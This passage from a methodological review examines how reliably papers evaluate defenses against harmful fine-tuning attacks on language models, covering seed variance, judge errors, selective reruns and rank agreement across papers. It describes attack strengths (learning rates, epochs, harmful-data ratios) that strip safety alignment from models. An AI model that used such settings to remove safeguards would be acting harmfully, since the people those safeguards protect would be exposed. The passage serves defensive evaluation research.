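| 2,500 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

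If they used their standard 1,000 test prompts here, only the gap at n = 500 is clearly larger than its margin of error. The combination scores lower in all five rows, which is mildly encouraging, but the rows probably share test prompts and aligned models, so they are not independent confirmations.

### Errors outside the margin

A margin calculated this way covers only variation from sampling the prompts. It leaves out variation from retraining the model, which may be larger. The scores from two apparent runs of Booster's default settings, 8.3 and 4.0, are four standard errors apart.

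It also takes every verdict of the classifier as correct. Suppose the classifier catches a fraction s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of the safe ones. If the true harmful rate is t, the expected score is

measured rate = s · t + f · (1 − t)

With invented values of s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, Booster's score of 8.3 would correspond to a true rate of 3.9%, and Vaccine's score of 28.3 to a true rate of 27.4%. More than half of Booster's apparent failures would be false alarms. If the error rates were the same for every method, the ranking would not change.

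Classifier errors that depend on a method's style of answering could change the ranking of the methods. A net 38 misjudged answers in 1,000 would erase the gap between Vaccine and RepNoise. The classifier's verdicts can be debatable. For example, Vaccine's answer to the question about the search dog muddles the request into advice about burying a Labrador, and the classifier marked it as violence and as aiding and abetting.

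In an extreme case, Akram and colleagues also used a harm score that counts words such as "illegal" and "weapon". They show that a polite refusal can score 30 because it contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address", while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores zero. After the attack, the keyword score improved for two of the three defenses because the refusals containing those words disappeared. Testing on ten thousand prompts would have made the score very precise but would not have corrected this false improvement.

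The remedy is to have people check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts for each method and correct the scores for the errors they find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites related work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on calibrating an imperfect AI judge to certify that a failure rate is below some limit.

The formula applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test set. Booster's margin of 1.7 points estimates how far its score might move on another 1,000 BeaverTails questions, but doesn't bound the change for requests in another language or hidden inside a story. RepNoise's failure against attack data from HEX-PHI shows that changing the source can move the score by far more than a few points. Measuring this effect requires a separate score and margin on prompts from another source, but no further training.

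## Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same training script can produce quite different models. The script makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, based on a number called the random seed. Seed variance is how much a defense's harmful score changes when only the seed changes. A margin of error calculated over the test prompts describes only one trained model, so it doesn't include seed variance. A provider who adopts a published defense usually has to train a new model, and seed variance determines how much its score may differ from the published one.

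### What the seed controls

| Stage | Choices that depend on the seed |
|---|---|
| Alignment, any method | starting values of the adapter, order of the alignment examples |
| Alignment, particular defenses | the noise that RepNoise draws at every layer, the simulated attacks that TAR trains against, the harmful examples that share a batch in Booster and BECON |
| The user's fine-tuning | which harmful and benign examples enter the data, their order, starting values of the new adapter |
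| Answering the test prompts | each word, if the model samples its answers |

In the usual form of LoRA, one of the two adapter matrices starts at zero and the other starts with random values. Their product is zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior at first, but the random matrix determines which directions the early updates can take. The choice of harmful examples also matters because the sample is small. With p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the attacker uses 100 examples from a pool of about 5,000, and one sample may contain more of some kinds of harm than another.

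Decoding, the step in which the model picks the words of its answer, seems to matter least. Many experimenters use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. After three attacks on RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues compared it with nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable words. The harmfulness scores were 0.13, 0.11 and 0.12 with greedy decoding and 0.13, 0.09 and 0.12 with sampling.

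A team can reseed the defense, the attack or both. Let σ_D² be the variance that comes from retraining the defense and σ_A² the variance from rerunning the attack on the same defended model. If the team trains k defended models and attacks each one r times, then

variance of the average score = σ_D² / k + σ_A² / (k · r)

With a single defended model, k = 1 and the first term remains σ_D² however many times the team repeats the attack. The spread of the repeated scores estimates only σ_A, so it doesn't show how large σ_D is.

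The tests of TAR have this limitation. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used TAR to suppress hazardous knowledge in an eight-billion-parameter model, then tried to restore it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. They ran each attack three times with different seeds and reported the averages. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy after the attacks averaged 35.2% for TAR and 61.3% for the best of the four methods they compared it with. Two of those four were baselines they had designed.

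The TAR average covers up to 78 attack runs, so chance variation in any one attack has little effect on it. But Tamirisa and colleagues describe repeating the attacks, not TAR's training, which takes 750 steps and samples simulated attacks at random. A second TAR model might be as robust as the first or much weaker, and the three repeats of the attacks cannot show which. The result for the four comparison methods looks stable, since they all ended between 61.3% and 66.0%.

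Small discrepancies are hard to interpret without a measure of spread. In a separate experiment on refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues give TAR's average attack success rate as 61.7% in the text and 63.9% in the table. The difference could come from a rerun or an editing error.

Repeated runs also have to be independent. If a data loader uses its own fixed seed, it presents the examples in the same order whatever seed the user enters, and the runs agree more closely than they should. Logging the first few examples of each run is an easy way to check for this.

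An attacker who holds the weights can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so the most harmful run may be a better summary than the average over seeds. The defender can also train several models before release and choose the one that resists best. This is legitimate if the defender selects the model with different attacks from those in the final test and counts the extra training as part of the method's compute.

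### RepNoise and seed 42

Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for their main results and reported in an appendix that RepNoise is very sensitive to the seed. The table below gives their harmfulness scores for three seeds, with averages added. The attacks differ in learning rate and in the number of harmful examples.

| Attack | No defense | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 42 | Average of the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
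| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The seed made almost no difference in the weakest of these attacks, but in the strongest, RepNoise worked with seed 42 and gave no protection with the other two seeds. The paper's main table reports 0.12 for the strongest attack, while the average over the three seeds is 0.54.

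None of the nine scores lies between 0.13 and 0.75. The attack seems either to fail or to succeed completely, so the average of 0.54 is misleading because no model scored near it. Reporting that one model in three resisted is more informative, but this is still a rough estimate, since the exact 95% interval for one success in three runs extends from 1% to 91%.

This pattern would make sense if a defense breaks at some threshold of attack strength. Attacks well below the threshold would fail with every seed, and attacks well above it would always succeed. Near the threshold, small differences between runs would decide the outcome. Seed variance would then be largest for attacks of intermediate strength, which also best separate good defenses from bad ones.

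The text and table in the appendix give conflicting results for seed 17. In the text, Rosati and colleagues write that RepNoise with this seed withstood up to three epochs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, and 10,000 examples for one epoch at every learning rate low enough to leave the model fluent. With seed 7, they write, it failed after one epoch at 8 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the same result for seed 7 but shows RepNoise with seed 17 failing against both attacks at that rate. Swapping the labels for seeds 7 and 17 would not resolve the conflict, because in the table RepNoise survives the attack with 10,000 examples only with seed 42. In both the text and the table, RepNoise fails with at least one seed against an attack it is reported to withstand in the main results.

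Another sentence in the appendix is probably missing the word "not". As written, it says that they cherry-picked the seeds, but the reason it gives, that they used the standard seed of 42 throughout, supports the opposite claim. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they chose 42 at random and did not optimize against it.

Even an arbitrarily chosen seed can favor a method if the team tunes the method's other settings with that seed. Rosati and colleagues searched over five values of α, six of β, seven learning rates and three epoch counts, for up to 630 combinations. They report that seed 42 was the default for every experiment, so the search probably found settings that work well with that seed.

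The same search gives reason to doubt that the effects of RepNoise's hyperparameters are well understood. Under the strongest attack, doubling the defense's learning rate raised the harmfulness score from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second epoch of defense training raised it to 0.78. Changing β from 0.001 to 0.01 gave a score of 0.38, and changing it to 0.0001 gave 0.75. Rosati and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method needs careful tuning. But each setting appears to have had a single run, and RepNoise resisted this attack with only one seed in three, so some of the settings might have worked with another seed.

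A significance test in the paper doesn't account for variation between training runs. Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise's resistance is significant by a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, with p < 0.001. This value cannot come from comparing six attack scores with six others, because the smallest one-sided p-value for samples of that size is 1/924, or 0.00108. The test presumably used the scores of individual answers. It would then show that one trained model is safer than another across test prompts, but not whether the next model trained with the same method would also be safer.

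Seed variance could also explain why RepNoise failed in the Booster table, where Huang and colleagues found almost no protection with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B and none with Qwen2-7B. If RepNoise failed with two seeds in three in that pipeline too, and each model had one run, all three would fail about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). The failure rate is a guess from another experiment, so this doesn't show that bad seeds caused the result, but one run on each of three models would not be enough to rule them out.

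### Three seeds for RepNoise and BECON

Nguyen and colleagues used one seed for most of their tests against attackers who hold the weights. RepNoise beat BECON in some of these tests, so they reran both methods with two more seeds in two settings. In one setting, the attack lasts 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. In the other, it uses a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and apparently lasts five epochs. The table gives the harmful scores.

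| Attack | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

With the first seed, RepNoise leads by 11.7 points in the 20-epoch attack. With the other two seeds, BECON leads by 19.7 and 12.3 points, so BECON leads on average. At the higher learning rate, a 24.7-point lead for RepNoise shrinks to less than one point.

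Three seeds are enough to discredit the single-seed ranking but not to replace it. The 95% confidence interval for a mean of k runs with standard deviation s is

mean ± t · s / √k

where t allows for the uncertainty in s itself. For three runs t is 4.30, more than twice the 1.96 that applies to large samples. In the 20-epoch attack this gives 32.3 ± 36.9 for RepNoise and 25.6 ± 4.1 for BECON. RepNoise's interval runs from below zero, which is impossible for a harmful score, to 69. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and RepNoise's results in its own paper look nothing like a normal distribution, so the interval is only a rough guide. It is still wide enough to contain the whole interval for BECON.

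The difference between the means is 6.8 points, with a standard error of 8.6. If the standard deviations in the table were exact, a team would need about 38 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5% level. Few teams would run that many, and few providers would care about the result, because the spread between RepNoise models is much larger than the difference in means.

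The evidence that RepNoise is less stable is much stronger. In the 20-epoch attack, its variance is 80 times that of BECON. If both methods had the same true variance and normal errors, a ratio this extreme in either direction would occur about 2.5% of the time. At the higher learning rate, the ratio is about 650, which would occur 0.3% of the time under the same assumptions. So for a provider who can train only one model, BECON's more predictable result is a better reason to prefer it than the difference in means.

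RepNoise gets its lowest score with the first seed and its highest with the second in both attacks. This variation may come from training the defense, if each seed produced a different defended model and both attacks started from it. It could also come from the attacks, if the seed fixes the same data order in both settings. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the defenses or only reran the attacks.

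Readers could have suspected a lucky seed from the original sweep. RepNoise's harmful score fell from 13.02 at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.63 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, although the higher rate makes the attack stronger and should do more damage. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the next rate in the sweep, the score rose to 54.51.

### Rerunning only the losses

Nguyen and colleagues describe the two settings they reran as the ones where RepNoise had beaten BECON. But in their tables, RepNoise also beat BECON in two other settings, with lower scores after 50 epochs (43.35 against 50.21) and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ (52.36 against 54.79). The sweeps cover 11 different attacks. RepNoise did better on four and BECON on seven, and BECON's seven wins still come from a single seed.

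Rerunning only the settings in which one's own method lost biases the comparison in that method's favor. A method can lose because it is worse or because it was unlucky, and unlucky losses tend to disappear in a rerun. Lucky wins would tend to disappear too, but they stay in the results because the settings that produced them are not rerun.

Suppose two methods are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, so that each wins about half of the single-seed comparisons. One team adds two seeds wherever its own method lost and compares the means over all three seeds. About 30% of its losses become wins, which raises its share of wins from about half to 65%.

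The bias may have had little effect here. The first seed was unusually good for RepNoise in both reruns, and if that seed produced a better defended model, it probably helped RepNoise throughout the sweep. More seeds might then widen BECON's leads. To their credit, Nguyen and colleagues also print every score, so readers can do these calculations themselves. Even so, the fair procedure is to choose which settings to rerun before seeing the results, or to rerun them all.

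### When the spread is small

Most methods in this literature probably vary less between runs than RepNoise. Nguyen and colleagues trained a reduced version of BECON three times on Qwen2-7B, keeping only the terms that reshape the curvature of the harmful loss. The harmful scores were 7.29 ± 1.03 on SST2, 7.10 ± 0.93 on AGNEWS and 3.62 ± 1.47 on GSM8K, compared with 33.86, 31.00 and 14.54 for the undefended model.

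The number after a plus-minus sign can be a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. For three runs with standard deviation s, the standard error is 0.58 s and the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 2.48 s. Here the number is the standard deviation. Where Nguyen and colleagues also print the individual scores, recalculating the standard deviation from them confirms that they divide by k − 1, where k is the number of runs. Dividing by k would have given 12.12 instead of 14.84 for RepNoise.

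The conclusion still holds after the conversion, since even the upper end of the 95% interval on GSM8K (3.62 ± 3.65) is only half of the undefended model's score. Smaller differences are left in doubt. With Llama-3.1-8B on AGNEWS, fine-tune accuracy was 83.80 ± 0.62 for Booster and 84.20 ± 0.14 for BECON. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a win for BECON, but the difference of 0.40 points is about as large as its standard error of 0.37.

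Very little variation can indicate a reporting error. When the harmful ratio p varies on GSM8K, Vaccine's average accuracy over three seeds is 11.77% at p = 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. Four sets of runs would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places, and another table in the paper gives 11.70% for p = 0.2. Someone may have copied one value across the row.

Even an accurate standard deviation over seeds leaves out most of the test-set error, because all runs are tested on the same prompts. In the attack at 5 × 10⁻⁵, BECON's scores have a standard deviation of 0.79 points. But with only 699 test prompts, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.78 points for a score of 33.43 from the choice of prompts alone. If each run had used its own sample of prompts, the scores would typically have differed by at least that much.

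To see what the shared prompts hide, let π_j be the chance that a newly trained model answers prompt j harmfully, and let q be the average of these chances over all prompts. Then

q(1 − q) = variance of π_j across prompts + average of π_j(1 − π_j)

The variance term comes from some prompts being harder to refuse than others. Hard prompts raise the scores of all runs together, just as they do for different methods, so this term doesn't add to the spread over seeds. The other term does, because it comes from prompts on which the outcome changes from run to run. In the extreme case where every run fails on exactly the same prompts, the standard deviation over seeds is zero, but the test-set error still has its full size.

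A better standard error for the mean of k runs on m shared prompts combines both sources:

SE ≈ √( s² / k + q(1 − q) / m )

This calculation slightly overstates the standard error because it counts the variation from changing prompts twice. In the 20-epoch attack, it gives a standard error of 1.9 points for BECON and 8.7 for RepNoise. Ten times as many prompts would reduce these to 1.1 and 8.6. A larger test set would therefore make BECON's result more precise but barely help RepNoise, which needs more training runs.

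### What repeats cost

The usual reason for reporting one seed is limited compute. Nguyen and colleagues give this reason for their open-weight experiments. They also report that training Llama-2-7B takes 2.6 hours with RepNoise, 2.7 with TAR and 5.7 with BECON, so training two more models with each defense would take 22 hours in total. Some of these models may already have existed, since BECON has the same hyperparameters in the fine-tuning-service experiments, where they report averages over three seeds.

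Repeating all 11 attacks adds 285 epochs per defended model, compared with 25 for the two that Nguyen and colleagues reran, because the sweep includes attacks of 50, 75 and 100 epochs. The 285 epochs would take about 1.4 hours at the speed Huang and colleagues report for the Booster pipeline (0.10 hours for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples), or about seven hours with all 4,986 harmful examples. The full set of repeats would have taken several times as long as the partial one, but still only days on one GPU.

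Rosati and colleagues report that training the RepNoise defense took 1 hour and 52 minutes on four A40 GPUs, which they price at about 2.80 Canadian dollars. An attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes, or 1.40 dollars if one pays for the whole hour. Adding two seeds to the RepNoise row of their main table would have required two more defense runs and twelve more attacks. At these rates, the runs would have taken at most nine hours and cost at most 22.40 dollars, not counting the time to generate and judge the answers.

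The Booster table, at less than nine hours of training, would take about 26 hours with three seeds.

Limited compute is a much better reason to use a single seed during the hyperparameter search than in the final runs. Training all 630 combinations in RepNoise's grid would take at least 1,176 hours (49 days) on the same four GPUs, and using three seeds would triple that. A team can reasonably search with one seed and then retrain the best setting with several new ones. For TAR, which repeatedly simulates 64-step attacks during training and uses a larger model, a small university group may not have enough compute to repeat the defense even a few times.

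A team with a fixed budget also has to divide it between training more defended models and attacking each one more often. If a defense run costs c_D and an attack costs c_A, the number of attacks per model that gives the most precise average is

r = (σ_A / σ_D) · √( c_D / c_A )

RepNoise takes 112 minutes to train and 26 minutes to attack. If both stages contribute equal variance, the best number of attacks per defended model, r, is about 2. If most of the variance comes from the defense, as the RepNoise scores may suggest, it is best to run one attack per model and use the remaining compute time to train new models.

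## Whether papers agree on the ranking

The Booster paper (Huang et al.) and the BECON paper (Nguyen et al.) both report results for SFT, Vaccine, Lisa and Booster on Llama-2-7B with n = 1,000. Comparing their tables shows whether a second team, with its own data splits and training runs, found the same ranking.

### The same rows in two papers

Both teams report harmful scores at p = 0.2:

| Task | Team | SFT | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
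|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Huang and colleagues | 61.70 | 55.20 | 39.10 | 25.50 |
| SST2 | Nguyen and colleagues | 36.29 | 44.16 | 22.94 | 14.31 |
| GSM8K | Huang and colleagues | 40.00 | 24.60 | 14.90 | 17.30 |
| GSM8K | Nguyen and colleagues | 23.94 | 23.60 | 5.86 | 9.06 |

The harmful ratio in the second row is an inference. Nguyen and colleagues don't label their SST2 column with a value of p, but their default is 0.2. The GSM8K harmful scores in the same table also exactly match a column they label p = 0.2 elsewhere, so the SST2 scores almost certainly use p = 0.2 too.

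All eight scores are lower in the BECON paper, by 1.0 to 25.4 points. The largest drop is for SFT on SST2. Variation between runs probably can't explain it, because the Booster paper's three scores for what should be the same undefended SST2 experiment at p = 0.1 (33.7, 31.8 and 27.0) span only 6.7 points. A harmful score from one paper therefore can't be substituted for a score from the other, but the methods might still rank in the same order.

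### Rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of methods and checks whether both papers put the same one ahead. If C pairs have the same order in both papers and D pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means that the papers disagree on as many pairs as they agree on.

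On SST2, the order of the four methods from safest to least safe is Booster, Lisa, Vaccine, SFT in the Booster paper and Booster, Lisa, SFT, Vaccine in the BECON paper. Only Vaccine and SFT swap places, so the papers agree on five of the six pairs and τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. On GSM8K, both papers have the order Lisa, Booster, Vaccine, SFT, so τ = 1.

These values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because four methods can be ranked in only 24 ways. Two random rankings would match exactly one time in 24 and reach a value of at least 0.67 one time in six.

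The papers share three more GSM8K settings. The orders below run from safest to least safe and use the appendix of the Booster paper:

| p | Huang and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Vaccine, Lisa, Booster, SFT | Booster, Lisa, Vaccine, SFT | 0 |
| 0.1 | Booster, Lisa, Vaccine, SFT | Booster, Lisa, Vaccine, SFT | 1 |
| 0.15 | Booster, Lisa, Vaccine, SFT | Lisa, Booster, SFT, Vaccine | 0.33 |
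| 0.2 | Lisa, Booster, Vaccine, SFT | Lisa, Booster, Vaccine, SFT | 1 |

Rankings also change within a single paper. In the Booster paper, raising the share of harmful data (p) from 0.05 to 0.2 reorders the same four methods, with τ = 0.67 between the two rankings on SST2 and 0.33 on GSM8K. This changes the ranking about as much as changing the research team does.

A high τ can depend on very small differences. The perfect agreement on GSM8K at p = 0.2 depends on Vaccine's lead of 0.34 points over SFT in the BECON paper, which is two or three of the 699 answers. It also depends on Lisa's lead of 2.4 points over Booster in the Booster paper, which is within test-set error. If both pairs had been in the opposite order, τ would have been 0.33. The one disagreement on SST2 is better supported. Vaccine beats SFT by 6.5 points in one paper and loses by 7.9 in the other, and each gap is about three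 standard errors.

### An unchanged order with a different finding

Kendall's τ ignores the size of the gaps, so it can hide a changed result. On GSM8K, Vaccine's harmful score was lower than SFT's by the following number of points:

| p | Huang and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 14.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 15.4 | 0.3 |

In the Booster paper, Vaccine's benefit grows as the user's data becomes more harmful. In the BECON paper, the benefit starts small and disappears by p = 0.15. A provider would adopt Vaccine based on the first results and ignore it based on the second, although the two papers' rankings at p = 0.2 are identical.

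The proportion of the undefended model's harmful score that a defense removes is more informative here:

reduction = 1 − HS of the defense / HS of SFT

At p = 0.2 the reductions are:

| Defense | SST2, Huang | SST2, Nguyen | GSM8K, Huang | GSM8K, Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 59% | 61% | 57% | 62% |
| Lisa | 37% | 37% | 63% | 76% |
| Vaccine | 11% | −22% | 39% | 1% |

Booster and Lisa do about as well in the second paper as in the first, even though every raw score fell. The close match is partly luck, since at p = 0.05 on GSM8K Booster removes 48% in one paper and 84% in the other. But both defenses clearly work in both papers, and the papers disagree only about whether Vaccine is useful.

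The rest of the BECON paper's main table supports this. It covers three tasks on each of three models, and Booster and Lisa have lower harmful scores than SFT in all nine combinations. Vaccine is worse than SFT in six of them, but in the Booster paper it is worse only on AlpacaEval.

Results for fine-tune accuracy are similar on GSM8K, where Booster has the highest accuracy and Lisa the lowest in both papers at p = 0.2. On SST2, the two papers' accuracy rankings are uncorrelated (τ = 0), but all eight accuracies lie between 91.7% and 93.4%, so the rankings depend on small differences.

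### What could have changed the scores

The two experiments differ in their data splits, test questions, warm-up and batch size. Nguyen and colleagues also average over three seeds, while Huang and colleagues report single scores without a measure of spread.

Using more seeds or fewer test questions changes the precision of a score but not its expected value, so neither explains a 25-point drop. The content of the questions, the source of the attack data, or the warm-up could explain it, but no published run separates their effects.

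Gemma-2-9B needed too much memory for batches of 16, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it with batches of 10, as Huang and colleagues had. Undefended Gemma still had an SST2 harmful score of only 40.8 at p = 0.2, compared with 64.3 at p = 0.1 in the Booster paper. Vaccine also did worse than SFT on all three tasks with this model. The larger batches may have contributed to the differences on Llama-2-7B, but the lower harmful scores and Vaccine's poor results also occurred with batches of 10.

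Another way to compare the papers is to match them on SFT's harmful score instead of on p. For Llama-2-7B, SFT scores in the BECON paper are close to those in the Booster paper at half the harmful ratio. The first number in each cell below comes from Huang and colleagues and the second from Nguyen and colleagues:

| Setting | SFT | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, p = 0.05 and 0.1 | 14.8 / 15.6 | 4.5 / 13.1 | 4.9 / 3.8 | 7.7 / 2.9 |
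| GSM8K, p = 0.1 and 0.2 | 23.2 / 23.9 | 10.5 / 23.6 | 10.0 / 5.9 | 9.5 / 9.1 |
| SST2, p = 0.1 and 0.2 | 33.7 / 36.3 | 28.3 / 44.2 | 23.7 / 22.9 | 8.3 / 14.3 |

Lisa's scores are similar or lower in the second paper, while Booster's are higher in some cases and lower in others. Vaccine's are higher in every case, by 8.6 to 15.9 points. A difference in attack strength would have affected the other methods too, so the cause is more likely specific to Vaccine, such as its undisclosed value of ρ or a difference in the code. Lisa stood to gain most from the data overlap, but it did no worse after Nguyen and colleagues removed the overlap.

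This matching is approximate, and it fails on Qwen2-7B. From the Booster paper (p = 0.1) to the BECON paper (p = 0.2), that model's SFT score falls from 37.9 to 14.5 on GSM8K but rises from 25.5 to 33.9 on SST2. No single correction for attack strength would make the two papers comparable on every model.

### Papers that match only in part

Other papers contain rows for the same methods, but few belong in the same table. The closest by name is the work on Antidote, the defense that removes weights associated with harmful answers after the user's training. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, also used Llama-2-7B and SST2, and one of their columns has n = 1,000 and p = 0.2:

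| Method | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.9 | 94.72 |
| RepNoise | 77.6 | 92.66 |
| Vaccine | 79.0 | 93.92 |
| LDIFS | 64.6 | 91.17 |
| Antidote | 60.7 | 92.43 |
| Lisa | 52.4 | 33.72 |

LDIFS is a fine-tuning-stage defense that limits how far the model's internal features drift. The three methods that this column shares with both of the other papers rank in the order Lisa, SFT, Vaccine, as in the BECON paper. But Vaccine's 2.1-point deficit is within test-set error, and Lisa's first place is of no use to a customer because the model gets two thirds of the answers wrong on a two-label task.

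The settings behind the column also differ greatly from the shared setup. The LoRA rank is 256 instead of 32, and the learning rate for the user's data is 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual value. The alignment data is the safe BeaverTails samples from the original Vaccine experiment, and the undefended model had a harmful score of 52.3 even after training on 5,000 clean examples. With a starting point this weak and an attack this strong, SFT, RepNoise and Vaccine all end up close to 80%, which leaves little room for one to beat another.

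The same paper tests how the attack's learning rate affects each defense on GSM8K, with n = 5,000 and p = 0.2. Vaccine beat SFT by 6.3 points at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, by 4.3 at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and by 0.7 at 1 × 10⁻⁵, but lost by 2.8 at 1 × 10⁻⁴. The best of the six methods also changed with each increase in the rate. Vaccine had the lowest score at the smallest rate, followed by Lisa, LDIFS and Antidote at the next three.

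*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the shared recipe, including its LoRA rank, batch size and number of epochs. But its learning rate for the user's data is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the usual value, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others either. At p = 0.1, harmful scores rise more slowly with Vaccine and RepNoise than with SFT. The Booster paper reports a difference in the same direction for Vaccine.

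Copied baseline scores are easy to mistake for agreement between papers. Hu and colleagues seem to have copied the SST2 baseline scores in the Bayesian Data Scheduler paper from the Booster paper. Comparing the two papers' rankings of these baselines would give τ = 1, but only because both sets of scores would come from the same runs.

Nguyen and colleagues ran only Antibody's alignment stage at the default GSM8K setting and found a harmful score of 10.87, higher than Booster's 9.06. The comparison is fair because Booster is an alignment-stage defense, but it doesn't rank the full Antibody method, which also reweights examples during the user's fine-tuning.

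### A column that disagrees with its own appendix

Anyone comparing papers on GSM8K has to choose between the two conflicting sets of scores that Huang and colleagues give for p = 0.1. Both sets appear in the preprint and in the published conference version. Fine-tune accuracy, shown in parentheses, helps to identify the likely cause:

| Method | Main table | Appendix, p = 0.05 | Appendix, p = 0.1 |
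|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.8 (15.2) | 14.8 (15.2) | 23.2 (16.1) |
| RepNoise | 16.6 (16.1) | 16.6 (16.1) | 23.8 (13.5) |
| Vaccine | 3.7 (15.3) | 4.5 (13.9) | 10.5 (13.6) |
| Lisa | 5.1 (12.0) | 4.9 (12.8) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| Booster | 6.4 (17.1) | 7.7 (18.9) | 9.5 (18.1) |

For SFT and RepNoise, both the harmful scores and the accuracies match the appendix exactly at p = 0.05, so these rows almost certainly come from that setting. The other three harmful scores differ from the p = 0.05 column by at most 1.3 points and from the p = 0.1 column by 3.1 to 6.8. The five methods also rank in the same order as at p = 0.05 (τ = 1), but not as at p = 0.1 (τ = 0.4). Most likely, the whole column shows results at p = 0.05, with separate runs for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. The appendix repeats the 23.2 for SFT in its comparisons by sample number and by model, but all three tables probably reuse one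 run.

If this is an error, it didn't help Booster, the paper's own method. Booster is third in the main table, 8.4 points ahead of SFT, and first in the appendix at p = 0.1, where it leads SFT by 13.7 points. Replacing the main table's column with the appendix results wouldn't change how the methods rank on their four-task averages, and Booster would still be narrowly ahead of Lisa (15.4 against 16.2).

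The choice between Booster's main table and its appendix matters more when comparing papers. At p = 0.1 on GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues report 15.6 for SFT, close to the 14.8 in Booster's main table. That similarity could suggest that the two attacks were equally strong and that Vaccine failed to replicate, since it scores 13.1 in one paper and 3.7 in the other. At this setting, the ranking in Booster's main table has τ = 0 with the BECON paper's ranking, while the appendix ranking has τ = 1.

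The BECON paper has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of their method with only the loss term that resembles Booster's. This version's harmful score on GSM8K is 10.40 in one table and 8.92 in another. Booster's score is 9.06, so the reduced version is slightly worse than Booster in the first table and slightly better in the second.

### First place in one's own paper

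To see whether a new defense's success carries over, one can count how often each method has the lowest harmful score in its own paper and in later papers. The counts below include each distinct setting with harmful data once and exclude the disputed GSM8K column.

In the Booster paper, Booster has the lowest harmful score in 14 of 21 settings, Lisa in five and Vaccine in two. In the BECON paper's fine-tuning-service experiments, BECON leads in 11 of 13 settings and Booster in the other two. In the Antidote paper, Antidote leads in 11 of 21 settings. Wang and colleagues, who include Booster and Antidote as baselines, report the lowest harmful score for Panacea at every harmful ratio.

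On these counts, Booster falls from first place in two thirds of its own settings to first place in about one in seven of the later ones. But the later paper has an additional competitor, and its authors had a reason to publish only if that competitor did well. A fairer test removes BECON's row and asks how Booster does against the methods it originally faced:

| Task | Booster first in its own paper | Booster first in the BECON paper, without BECON |
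|---|---|---|
| SST2 and AGNEWS | 11 of 11 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 3 of 9 | 3 of 7 |
| AlpacaEval | 0 of 1 | not tested |

Booster shows no sign of doing better in its own paper than in other teams' tests. Another team found it just as strong on the two classification tasks and just as mixed on mathematics. The 13 results aren't independent, because the settings within each paper share models and test questions, but they are much better evidence for Booster than its first places in its own paper.

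Papers disagree on whether Vaccine beats SFT. It does in 20 of 21 settings in the Booster paper, which comes from the group that invented Vaccine, but in only three of nine in the main table of the BECON paper. The difference could arise because the Booster group was running its own method. However, the Antidote paper has the same first author as the Vaccine paper, and its setup still suited Vaccine badly, with an average harmful score across harmful ratios of 73.7, slightly worse than SFT's 73.5.

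RepNoise does not have the lowest score in any of the 21 settings in the Booster paper. It does better in the BECON paper's open-weight experiments, where it performs best against four of the 11 attacks and TAR against none. Each of those four wins comes from a single seed, and the reruns put two of them in doubt.

Those experiments also show how much first place depends on which defenses are compared. In the main text, Nguyen and colleagues compare BECON with only TAR and RepNoise, and BECON leads in the other seven attacks. When they add Vaccine and Booster in an appendix, RepNoise leads in four attacks, and BECON and Booster lead in three each. Booster scores lower than BECON in six of the 11 attacks and higher in the other five.

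## What independent re-evaluations found

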